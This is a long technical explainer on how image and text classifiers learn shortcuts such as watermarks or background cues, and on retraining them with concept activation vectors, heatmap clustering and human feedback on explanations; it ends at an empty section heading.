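# Retraining classifiers away from shortcuts with concept directions and human feedback on explanations

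## What a shortcut is and what retraining has to change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the animal they show, skin images into harmless and malignant, or reviews into favourable and hostile. Many classifiers are neural networks, which developers train by showing them labelled examples and adjusting their internal numbers, the weights, until their answers match the labels. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in those examples but is not what the task is about. A network that depends on a shortcut can score well in every routine test, then fail when the cue is missing or appears in inputs from another class. One family of repairs trains such a network further, using either a person's feedback on the network's explanations or a direction inside the network that represents the cue.

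Suppose a picture library holds 1,000 photographs of horses and 1,000 of cows. An agency's watermark appears in the lower left corner of 950 horse photographs and no cow photographs. A classifier could then separate the two classes almost equally well by recognizing the animal or by checking that corner for the watermark.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carried a source tag. One classifier, an older design based on image statistics called Fisher vectors, relied mainly on the tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture lowered its score for "horse" considerably, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a deep neural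 network, gave almost the same answer with or without the tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers and competitors had overlooked the tags for many years.

Some papers call this fault Clever Hans behaviour, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) recounts the discovery in 1907 that Hans was reading the questioner's body language. An artifact is a shortcut that is a distinct thing in the input, such as a watermark or a ruler beside a mole.

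Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) calls a correlation between a feature and the label spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the task, and a shortcut only if a model bases its decisions on that correlation. By this definition, the PASCAL tag was a shortcut for the Fisher-vector classifier but not for the deep network, so only the Fisher-vector classifier needed a repair for it. Some spurious correlations come from careless data collection, as with the watermark, but others exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing more often in front of water. If the task were to classify habitats instead, the water would be relevant and the bird irrelevant. The intended task can't be determined from the images alone, so these repairs need a person.

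### Why ordinary accuracy misses it

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Developers usually make a test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test set contains the same shortcuts as the training data, and a classifier that relies on them can pass the test without learning the intended rule.

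Counting results by group shows the difference. A group label pairs an example's class with whether the shortcut is present, so two classes and one watermark make four groups. The invented counts below are for a network that relies entirely on the corner rule, evaluated on a test set from the same picture library.

| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
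| Horse, watermark | 950 | 190 | 190 | 100% |
| Horse, no watermark | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Cow, no watermark | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Cow, watermark | 0 | 0 | – | unknown |
| All pictures | 2,000 | 400 | 390 | 97.5% |

Overall accuracy is 97.5%, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is zero. A tester can fill the empty row by pasting the watermark onto cow pictures, which creates a poisoned test set. This network would label all of those cows as horses. Average group accuracy, the mean over the four groups, is then 50%, no better than random guessing.

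Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, added a watermark to photographs of faces and made it bold on 98% of the smiling faces and 2% of the others. Their network reached 94.0% accuracy on the validation pictures, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, but its worst-group accuracy there was 0.0%. Each rare group held only two validation pictures, so the 0.0% is weak evidence. The test set gives better evidence because it had 4,850 pictures in every group. Overall accuracy there fell to 51.3%, and worst-group accuracy was 7.3%.

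More training of the same kind would not fix this. On a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, Delzer and Bender's network classified every training picture correctly, including the eight in each rare group, but its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 1.8% because it had memorised the exceptions. The horse network could likewise memorise its 50 unmarked horses and keep the corner rule for everything else. Its training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, would then be close to zero, and nothing would push the weights towards a different rule. Steinmann and colleagues add that training tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy, and a watermark that never changes shape is both. Retraining therefore has to change the examples, the loss, or the signals that pass between the network's layers.

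### Attributions, heatmaps and fine-tuning

Before anyone can object to a model's reasons, they have to see them. An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction, and software often draws the scores over the picture as a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the network's output score f(x) and passes it backwards one layer at a time, with each neuron dividing its share among the neurons that fed it, until the shares reach the pixels. The total stays the same throughout:

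R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

where R_p is the share of pixel p. The input gradient is a simpler kind of attribution. It measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, which is a different quantity from how much of the present score the pixel accounts for.

On the PASCAL horse pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmap was brightest over the tag in the lower left corner, while the deep network's was brightest on the horse and rider. Anyone who can recognise a horse can see from these heatmaps that the Fisher-vector classifier needs correcting. Heatmaps are less useful when the cue isn't confined to one part of the image. For example, Delzer and Bender also worked with tissue slides from two hospitals whose equipment gave the images different colour casts, which covered the whole slide, including the tumour.

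Fine-tuning means continuing to train from the weights a network already has, sometimes in its later layers only. An alternative is to delete the affected pictures and train again from scratch. Anders and colleagues object that deletion also throws away useful features, and that the first training run may have taken a lot of compute. In the horse library, deletion would leave 50 horses against 1,000 cows.

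### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to find a cue inside the network instead of in the pixels. For any picture x, a layer with m neurons produces m numbers, its activations a(x), which amount to a point in an m-dimensional space. To find the watermark in that space, one collects activations from pictures with it and from pictures without it, then fits a linear classifier, which separates the two clouds of points with a flat boundary:

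w · a + b = 0

The weight vector w is perpendicular to that boundary (its normal) and points towards the watermarked side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept activation vector, or CAV, written v. If h(a) is the score for "horse" that the rest of the network computes from the activations, then

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

gives the rate at which the score rises as the activations move a small step in the watermark direction. A large positive S across many pictures means that more watermark makes more horse.

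Kim and colleagues got results from as few as 30 example pictures, but warned that the procedure returns a vector for any set of images, even a random one. They therefore refitted each CAV, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and kept it only if the resulting scores differed consistently from chance.

To separate the shortcut from the class, Delzer and Bender fit the vector within a single class. In this example, that means comparing the 950 marked horses with the 50 unmarked ones. Comparing marked horses with unmarked cows instead would yield a direction that mixes "watermark" with "horse", and a correction along it would damage the network's ability to recognize horses.

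A second difficulty is that a linear classifier's weights are fitted to best separate activations with the concept from those without it, and the resulting direction can differ from the one in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a watermark raises one neuron by 1 and leaves a second unchanged, while some unrelated variation, perhaps lighting, moves both up and down together. Subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the lighting, so the classifier gives the second a negative weight, which tilts the CAV away from the watermark's true direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) calculate the size of this tilt in *Navigating Neural Space*. If the shared variation has variance 1 and runs at 45 degrees, and each neuron has independent noise of variance σ², then for a weight of 1 on the first neuron the preferred weight on the second is −0.5/(σ² + 0.5). At σ² = 0.1 that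 is −0.83, and the CAV points about 40 degrees away from the true direction.

Their pattern-based CAV turns the regression round. Instead of predicting the concept label t from the activations, it predicts each neuron's activation from the label:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

If t is 1 for pictures with the watermark and 0 for the rest, and a share p of pictures have the watermark, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' mean activations, and the variance of t equals p(1 − p). Their ratio is therefore the mean activation with the watermark minus the mean without it. In the two-neuron case this correctly gives (1, 0). Lighting that is unrelated to the watermark has the same expected mean in both groups, so the subtraction removes it on average, although with only 50 unmarked horses some will remain by chance. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives the same difference-of-means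 formula and describes it as more robust to noise.

Pahde and colleagues tested the idea on data where they could switch a concept on and off, including timestamps on skin images and raised brightness on hand X-rays. The resulting change in an image's activations gave them a true direction to compare the vectors against. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, the pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction, while the classifier-based ones were better at detecting whether the concept was present. The comparison somewhat favours the pattern-based vectors because they are computed from differences in activations, as is the true direction. A separate test avoided this problem by using synthetic birds where a single body part defined each class, so sensitivity scores should have shown full dependence on that part. Scores from the pattern-based vectors did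 so in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, where those from the classifier-based vectors fell short. In ResNet-18, every version succeeded.

Neither version removes real correlations. If the agency mostly photographs show jumping, most of the marked horses will appear with hurdles, and the difference of means will partly represent hurdles. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists as standing weaknesses of CAV scores that they absorb correlated concepts in this way and that they shift a lot after small changes to the example pictures. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) traces part of the instability to the random choice of comparison pictures and randomness in fitting the classifier.

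### What a person can supply

| Form of feedback | What the person supplies | What it changes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | The region to ignore in each affected picture, such as the lower left corner | The loss, which gains a penalty on attributions inside the region |
| Counterexample | A correctly labelled variant, such as a horse with noise over the watermark or a cow with the watermark added | The set of examples |
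| Rule | A statement about named concepts, such as "a watermark is no evidence for a horse" | The loss, which gains a penalty for breaking the rule |
| List of words | For text, the words that should or should not count | The loss, through attributions on those words, or the set of features the model may use |
| Concept direction | Examples sorted by whether they have the concept, from which software computes a CAV | The activations at one layer, or the loss, through a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV |
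| Group label | Class and watermark status for each example | How often, or how heavily, each group counts |

Masks require the most precise labeling, because someone has to outline the watermark wherever it appears. For a concept direction, someone only has to mark whether each image in a sample contains the watermark. SpRAy, which clusters attributions, can sometimes sort the images this way.

The horse library would rule out some of these options. Delzer and Bender note that Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups with high loss, needs examples in every group, and the library has no watermarked cows. Corrections through a CAV need pictures with and without the watermark in only one class, and the horse class has both. Counterexamples can supply the missing watermarked cows if someone can edit the pictures convincingly, which is easy for a watermark but much harder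 for a colour cast or a person's sex.

Penalizing a model's explanations may change its heatmaps without removing the shortcut. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated models to produce arbitrary attribution maps while keeping the predictions the same. A clean heatmap after retraining is therefore weak evidence of a repair unless predictions on a poisoned test set also improve.

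In 2017 Ross and colleagues introduced the right-for-the-right-reasons loss (RRR), which penalises input gradients in regions that a person has marked irrelevant. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) then added a user to the training loop, who reviews predictions with their explanations and returns corrections, such as copies of an image with the artifact replaced by noise. Meanwhile, Kim and colleagues had devised CAVs only to measure what a trained network responds to. In 2020 Anders and colleagues used them to correct networks with Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which uses the vector either to add the artifact's signal to examples of every class or to remove it. In 2023 Dreyer and colleagues returned to the gradient penalty with RR-ClArC, which penalises the gradient along the CAV instead of at marked pixels.

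## Finding the affected examples and describing the shortcut

The horse library is an easy case because the watermark is visible and always in the same corner. Developers usually start with less evidence, such as one odd heatmap or poor results at a new hospital. But retraining requires labels for the affected examples, a CAV fitted from those labels, or masks showing where the artifact is.

The search can't start with CAV scores because, as Anders and colleagues point out, someone has to name the concept before measuring it. Heatmaps don't require a named concept, but each one covers a single picture, and reading thousands of them is tiring and depends on the reader's attention and knowledge of the field. A few heatmaps that show no sign of a shortcut don't rule one out, since those pictures may not contain it.

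### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups pictures by where their heatmaps are bright. A person can then judge a few groups instead of thousands of pictures.

The software first computes an attribution map rᵢ for every picture in one class, such as all 1,000 horses. Running it on several classes together could produce clusters that merely reproduce the classes. It then builds a graph in which each map is a point linked to the maps most like it. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the strength of a link:

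sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Two identical maps get a strength of 1, and σ sets how quickly the strength falls as the maps become less similar. Maps that aren't among each other's nearest neighbours get 0.

The next step, the spectral embedding, turns the graph into a few coordinates per picture. If S is the table of link strengths and D is a diagonal table with each picture's total strength, the software computes

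L = I − D⁻¹S

and takes the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. The first entries of these eigenvectors are the coordinates of picture 1, the second entries those of picture 2, and so on.

Suppose there are four horse pictures. The heatmaps of pictures 1 and 2 are bright over the watermark, and those of pictures 3 and 4 are bright over the animal. If the graph links 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 and has no other links, then (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are eigenvectors of L with eigenvalue zero. Each picture's coordinates are its entries in these two vectors, so pictures 1 and 2 get (1, 0) and pictures 3 and 4 get (0, 1). Real graphs have weak links between groups, so the coordinates within a group are close instead of identical.

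A clustering program can now group the points, or a person can outline clusters by hand on a flat map drawn by t-SNE or UMAP, which reduce many-dimensional data to two dimensions. Either way, someone then has to open the pictures in each cluster, work out what their heatmaps have in common and decide whether it is a legitimate reason for the label. If it isn't, they mark the whole cluster as affected. Delzer and Bender give a clear example with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The zeros formed two distinct clusters, one that the network recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape.

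Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works best when the artifact is always in the same place. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, ran SpRAy on melanoma images from ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images. Images with the dark circular border left by a microscope formed a cluster, but images with rulers, which can lie anywhere, were scattered across the map. The ruler images clustered when SpRAy compared attributions at an inner layer, keeping only the largest value for each internal feature so that position no longer mattered.

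### Searching one internal feature at a time

Another way to search is to examine what each of the network's features responds to. Concept relevance propagation uses the same backward pass as layer-wise relevance propagation, but at a chosen layer it lets relevance through only one channel. A channel is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions. The resulting heatmap shows which part of the picture mattered to the prediction through that channel.

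The software then ranks the pictures by how much relevance the channel received and shows the top few with the unimportant parts darkened. It ranks by relevance instead of activation because a channel can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the answer. In the horse network, a person might find a channel whose top pictures all show the lower left corner, and those pictures could serve as the first labelled examples. The number of channels does not grow with the dataset.

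Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, used both searches on networks that estimate a child's bone age from a hand radiograph. Radiologists place a lead "L" beside the hand to record which side it is. The dataset's makers had scaled all the hands to a similar size, which made the letter larger in images of younger children, so a network could estimate age from the letter's size instead of the bones. Using concept relevance propagation, the researchers found that the networks used the marker, but no SpRAy cluster corresponded to it.

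One possible explanation is that SpRAy separates pictures only when a network treats them differently. If most of the radiographs contain an "L" and the network uses its size in all of them, there may be no separate group to find. A test in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* supports this. The researchers added static noise to half of the heart recordings in one disease class. The affected recordings formed a coherent group but didn't stand out as unusual. Another tool, which fits a set of typical explanations to the class, did show the problem. One of those explanations relied on the noise and covered 50% of the test recordings.

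SpRAy did better on chest X-rays that the researchers had brightened. The affected images formed a clear cluster, but a person couldn't see the brightness in the example pictures for individual channels. Running both searches therefore makes sense.

An unusual cluster can also be medically valid but rare, so an expert has to judge it. Anders and colleagues add that shortcuts are harder to detect than backdoors, which are trigger patterns that an attacker adds to training images while changing their labels. A shortcut usually appears alongside real evidence for the same class, so it affects the prediction less than a backdoor does.

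Most of these tests are only limited evidence that explanations reveal unsuspected shortcuts, though the "L" marker is closer to a real discovery. In the others, the researchers had inserted the artifact themselves or were looking for one already known in the dataset, so they could recognise the right cluster.

### How accurate the labels are

Delzer and Bender (April 2026) compared SpRAy's labels with the true ones. The table covers versions of their datasets with 1,000 pictures each, where the shortcut matched the label in 98% of cases, leaving ten exceptions in each class. The last column gives the share of pictures SpRAy assigned to a group that belonged there.

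| Shortcut | Rare group | True size | Size according to SpRAy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | Dark square on dark background | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Background brightness | Bright square on bright background | 10 | 11 | 81.8% |
| Watermark opacity | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 20.0% |
| Watermark opacity | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 58.3% |
| Colour cast | Tumour, from the hospital with mostly healthy slides | 10 | 11 | 72.7% |
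| Colour cast | Healthy, from the hospital with mostly tumour slides | 10 | no usable labels | – |
| Gender, for hair colour | Both rare groups | 10 each | no usable labels | – |

SpRAy put 30 faces in that group, and only six (20%) belonged there, so it found six of the ten real exceptions along with 24 false ones. Labels for the large groups in the watermark data were over 99% correct, but those groups are so big that we can learn little from this about finding exceptions. On a natural dataset of ovarian follicles, where the shortcut was size, accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 96.5% across the groups.

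SpRAy may have struggled with the watermark because every face in this dataset had one and only its opacity varied, whereas the source tag that SpRAy became known for finding was either present or absent. Delzer and Bender also suspect that ten varied faces were too few to produce a consistent pattern. SpRAy might do better on a larger collection with a distinct artifact, but this test doesn't show whether it would.

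Four automatic clustering methods almost never produced usable labels, possibly because the groups differed so much in size, though one of them, DBSCAN, occasionally gave acceptable results. Delzer and Bender made the labels in the table by drawing t-SNE and UMAP maps with many different settings and outlining the clusters by hand. UMAP separated groups more sharply but tended to break the large group into pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect. The researchers doubt that a practitioner who didn't already know the shortcut could reproduce their labels, so even the better figures may be optimistic.

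In some of the failures, SpRAy found other patterns. A few of the tissue slides, all in the healthy class, had a black bar across them. The bars stood out so strongly that SpRAy grouped these slides together instead of separating the two hospitals' colours. In the hair-colour data, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. These may be real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but the researchers couldn't measure their effect on accuracy without labels for them.

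Good clusters seem to depend on the heatmaps being alike within a group and different between groups, not on how readable they are. Clear heatmaps of faces sometimes led to poor clusters, while messy heatmaps of the squares often led to good ones.

### Fitting a CAV and using it to find more examples

Label errors affect the CAV. Of the 30 unsmiling faces labeled "bold", 24 actually have faint watermarks, so the difference between the two groups' mean activations would contain only about a fifth of the true watermark difference. Random errors would weaken the signal without changing its direction on average. However, SpRAy's errors are unlikely to be random, because it grouped those 24 faces based on similar attributions, and whatever they share may end up in the vector.

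Fitting the direction within one class also keeps it from picking up the difference between classes, as an invented example shows. Suppose one neuron in the horse network averages 4 for horses and 0 for cows, and a second averages 1 with the watermark and 0 without. Within the horse class, the difference in means between marked and unmarked pictures is (0, 1), which is the watermark alone. If the unmarked group also includes the 1,000 cows, its average on the first neuron falls to about 0.19, and the difference becomes (3.81, 1). This vector is about 75 degrees from the watermark direction and mostly represents "horse".

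The developer also has to choose a layer. Later layers usually represent complex things more distinctly, but simple cues can be clearer in earlier layers. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, SpRAy separated background brightness better at layer 6 than at layer 12, the second-to-last, while the more complex shortcuts usually needed one of the last layers. No rule gives the right layer in advance, so developers try several and compare the results on held-out labelled pictures.

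Once a CAV exists, it can help to find affected pictures that the first search missed. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues compute a bias score for each picture x:

s(x) = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the picture's activations at the chosen layer and v is the CAV. The software ranks the pictures that currently have no artifact label and shows the highest-scoring ones to a person. That person corrects the labels, the software fits a new CAV, and the process repeats until the labels stop changing. As written, the procedure puts only supposedly clean pictures up for inspection. It can recover the four missed faces from the watermark example but won't remove the 24 false ones, so someone should check the starting set first.

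The researchers used classifier-based CAVs for this step because ranking examples requires detecting the concept, not finding its exact direction. A developer may therefore want a classifier-based vector for finding examples and a pattern-based one for correcting the network.

To test the ranking on new pictures, Pahde and colleagues used two measures. AUROC is the chance that a random affected picture scores higher than a random clean one. Average precision is stricter when affected pictures are rare, because it falls when many clean ones appear near the top of the list. These are the results for pacemakers in chest X-rays, using VGG16:

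| Convolutional layer | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 13 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Choosing layer 4 would have made a person look through many X-rays that show no pacemaker. Plasters on skin were much easier to find, with average precision of at least 0.98 at all four of these layers. The best single neuron reached only 0.29 to 0.44 on the same task, which supports using a direction instead of one neuron. But a single neuron sometimes did better. For timestamps on images of the digestive tract, one neuron in VGG16's last convolutional layer scored 0.83, compared with 0.43 for the CAV.

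Some high-scoring pictures in the supposedly clean groups contained unlabelled rulers, pacemakers or a barely visible trace of skin-marker ink, so the score finds labelling mistakes. The figures above measure how well a fitted CAV ranks new pictures, but they don't show how many rounds the process would need if it started from a handful of examples, or whether it would recover from a bad first cluster.

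### Turning the CAV into a mask

Some corrections need to know where the artifact is in each picture, and drawing thousands of outlines is slow. *Reveal to Revise* describes a way to get the outlines from the CAV. The software multiplies each activation by the matching entry in the vector:

R(x) = a(x) ∘ v

where ∘ means entry by entry. It then treats these products as relevance and propagates them back to the pixels using layer-wise relevance propagation.

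For example, with activations (3, 2, 0) and a CAV of (0.8, −0.1, 0.6), the products are (2.4, −0.2, 0). The third neuron contributes nothing because it is inactive in this picture, even though its CAV entry is large. The products add up to 2.2, the picture's bias score. The heatmap therefore shows why the picture scored highly for the watermark, whereas an ordinary heatmap shows why it scored highly for "horse".

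The result is a soft mask with a value for each pixel. The software converts it to a hard mask by applying a cut-off. It can choose the cut-off with Otsu's method, for example, which finds the value that best separates the pixels into two groups. Developers can also use a hard mask to cut out the artifact and paste it onto clean pictures to create a poisoned test set.

In 2025, Pahde and colleagues checked the masks using artifacts they had inserted themselves, so they knew the exact locations. Their overlap score is the area shared by the computed and true masks divided by the total area the two cover. For timestamps in ResNet50, the third of four blocks put 74% of the relevance inside the true region and gave an overlap of 0.65, compared with 28% and 0.42 for the first block.

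The best layer for finding pictures may be a poor one for drawing masks. In VGG16, layer 4 was the best of the four tested for ranking timestamp pictures and the worst for locating the timestamp. A developer who needs both should choose a layer for each task separately.

Masks for the microscope's dark circle were much worse by this measure, with an overlap of no more than 0.16. The networks focused on the circle's border, so the masks left out most of the dark area that a person would have marked. The low overlap may be less of a problem for retraining, because a mask of the border covers what needs correcting if the network was using only the border. When Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16 with the RRR penalty, accuracy on skin images with the circle added rose from 25% to 73% with either kind of mask. In ResNet50, however, the exact masks raised accuracy from 28% to 51% and the automatic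 hard masks only to 43%.

Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, make this step harder because methods that propagate relevance backwards are less reliable in them. The 2025 tests instead divided each picture into patches of similar pixels and estimated how much each patch contributed to the bias score, so the mask can only follow the shapes of those patches. Changes in brightness or colour across the whole picture can't be masked in any network, so correcting them requires the labels or the CAV itself.

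## Letting users correct a model's reasons one prediction at a time

Masks and CAVs describe a shortcut across a whole dataset before retraining starts, whereas in explanatory interactive learning (XIL) a person corrects the model one prediction at a time during training. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) built XIL on active learning, a method for cases where labels are expensive. Active learning starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool. The software repeatedly picks an example that should improve the model a lot, often one the model is uncertain about, and asks a person to label it. That person never sees why the model gives its answers, so they could fail to notice that it relies on a watermark.

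### The loop and its three cases

XIL adds an explanation to each question:

1. Choose an example x.
2. Compute the model's prediction ŷ and an explanation of it.
3. Show the user all three.
4. Collect the right label and, where the explanation is wrong, a correction C that lists the parts that shouldn't count.
5. Turn the correction into training material and retrain.
6. Repeat until the budget for questions runs out or the model is good enough.

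The loop works with any classifier and any method for explaining single predictions. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which makes many variants of an input by removing random words or image patches and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs, counting variants closer to the original more heavily. The formula has a weight w_j for each word or patch j, and at most k of these weights can be nonzero. Because the variants are random, explanations can differ between runs, so they ran LIME ten times and kept the words or patches that appeared most often.

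In the horse library, the user might first see a horse that the model labels "horse", with the heatmap bright on the animal. Both the label and the reason for it are right, so the user corrects nothing. The next image is an unmarked horse that the model labels "cow". The user supplies the right label, as in ordinary active learning. Because the model's prediction differs from that label, the training loss is high, and training changes the weights to reduce it.

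Next, the model correctly labels a picture of a horse, but the heatmap shows that it relied on the watermark. Confirming the label would teach the model almost nothing because the loss is already close to zero. This case needs a new kind of feedback, on the model's reason rather than its answer.

Teso and Kersting don't ask users to correct the explanation of a wrong prediction. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser version that allows this. In its example, a model labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow behind it. The user corrects the label and also marks the snow, which seems sensible because the label alone doesn't identify what caused the mistake.

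### Turning a correction into new examples

Teso and Kersting called their method CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes. The user's correction is the set

C = { j : |w_j| > 0 and the user believes part j is irrelevant }

For each part in C, the software makes c copies of the example, changing only that part and keeping the label, which the model had predicted correctly. The new content can be random, a chosen alternative, or the same part of another example from the same class. One correction therefore adds c × |C| examples.

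If a user corrects ten marked horse pictures by selecting the lower left corner, and c is 5, the training set gains 50 horse pictures with something else in that corner.

| | Before | After 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Horse pictures with the watermark | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 950 of 1,050 (90.5%) |
| Pictures without the watermark that show a horse | 50 of 1,050 (4.8%) | 100 of 1,100 (9.1%) |
| Pictures with the watermark that show a horse | 950 of 950 (100%) | 950 of 950 (100%) |

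The copies weaken the link between a missing watermark and "cow", and the corner rule now gets 100 training pictures wrong instead of 50. They don't weaken the link between the watermark and "horse", because there are still no watermarked cows. Corrections to cow pictures could add some, but only if the new content for the corner sometimes included the watermark. Ten corrections are also too few to balance the horse pictures, since getting as many horses without the watermark as with it would take 900 copies, or 180 corrections.

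What replaces the corner also matters. Corners from other horse pictures would put the watermark back in about 95% of the copies. Random pixels would avoid that but appear only in horse pictures, so the network could learn the noise as a new sign of "horse". Corners from cow pictures would be safer in this library, if the joins don't show.

Teso and Kersting use a linear classifier to explain why such copies work. Suppose φ lists an example's features, the classifier computes w · φ + b, and y is +1 or −1 depending on the class. A support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, requires

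y(w · φ + b) ≥ 1

with equality for the examples nearest the boundary. If two copies φ and φ′ with the same label both lie at that distance, subtracting one equation from the other gives

w · (φ − φ′) = 0

The copies (2, 3) and (2, −1) differ only in the irrelevant second feature, so their difference is (0, 4). The equation becomes 4w₂ = 0, so the classifier can no longer use that feature. Copies further from the boundary don't impose this condition, and the argument doesn't cover deep networks.

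### Tests with simulated users

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture had a 4 × 4 patch in a random corner. The patch's shade depended on the picture's class in the training set but was random in the test set. They trained a small neural network with and without corrections, and also with the RRR penalty on input gradients.

| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
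|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 copy per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 copies per picture | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 copies per picture | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| RRR | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Adding one copy of each picture produced most of the gain. Adding five made the training set six times as large but raised the result by less than four further points. Every training picture received a perfect correction, and nobody chose or reviewed individual examples, so the experiment shows the effect of complete feedback but not how many corrections a person would need to give.

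A second experiment did use the loop, with a simulated user. The task was to classify 5 × 5 grids of coloured pixels, and two rules fitted the labels equally well: the four corners all had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. The researchers treated one rule at a time as correct, and the simulated user corrected explanations that relied on other pixels. An SVM with an L1 penalty, which drives most weights to zero, normally favoured the top-row rule but moved clearly towards the corner rule when corrected. With the more common L2 penalty, which tends to spread weight over many features, corrections had little effect because the SVM could keep using both rules. Even perfect feedback can therefore fail if the type of model doesn't favour solutions that drop the unwanted feature.

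The third experiment used newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. A feature-selection program marked about a fifth of the words as relevant, and the simulated user rejected any other word that appeared in an explanation. Corrections consistently improved the explanations, as measured against the program's word list rather than a person's judgement.

### Sugar beet leaves and the jelly beneath them

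In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) worked with biologists on a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. They wanted to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. The dataset had 2,410 images, 504 of healthy tissue and 1,906 of infected tissue. All images of a disc went into the same data split, so a network couldn't score well on the test images by remembering individual leaves.

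One network used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. It reached 99% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, although only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers found this suspicious because plant phenotyping, the measurement of plant traits, is difficult. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's feature maps, weighting each by how strongly the class score depends on it. For infected samples, the heatmaps highlighted the agar instead of the leaf, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

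A plant physiologist reviewed the predictions and explanations and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers therefore made a mask for each image that covered everything except the leaf. They then retrained the network from its original starting weights with a form of RRR that penalises gradients at the last convolutional layer.

| Test with hyperspectral images | Without correction | With correction |
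|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, guessing would give 50% balanced accuracy. The last two rows are better evidence of a repair than the heatmaps, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by checking which heatmaps looked right. They had no test set free of the shortcut, so they created one by replacing the background. The uncorrected network's score ranged from 50% to 81% depending on the fill colour, and some of its drop in accuracy may have come from the images looking unfamiliar rather than from the missing agar signal.

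The correction worked less well on ordinary colour photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network still partly used the background. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 without getting acceptable explanations in every run. They suggest that the hyperspectral network could switch to differences in the leaf's reflectance outside visible light, which colour photographs don't record.

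Although this is the best-known application of XIL, it used very little interaction. The shortcut was always in the background, so the researchers could apply one judgement from one expert to the whole dataset instead of having her correct images one by one.

### What users made of the explanations

Teso and Kersting also showed 17 students three training sessions with identical predictions. Without explanations, six students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. Eleven believed it when the explanations came to match the correct rule, and two when they didn't. In an online study of 106 people by Schramowski and colleagues, wrong explanations lowered trust, but correct ones didn't raise overall trust significantly above the level without explanations.

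Participants in both studies only viewed explanations, so the results don't show how correcting them affects trust. Giving feedback may make people more critical. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that people who gave more feedback in an object-detection task judged the system more negatively.

### Altering an image until the prediction flips

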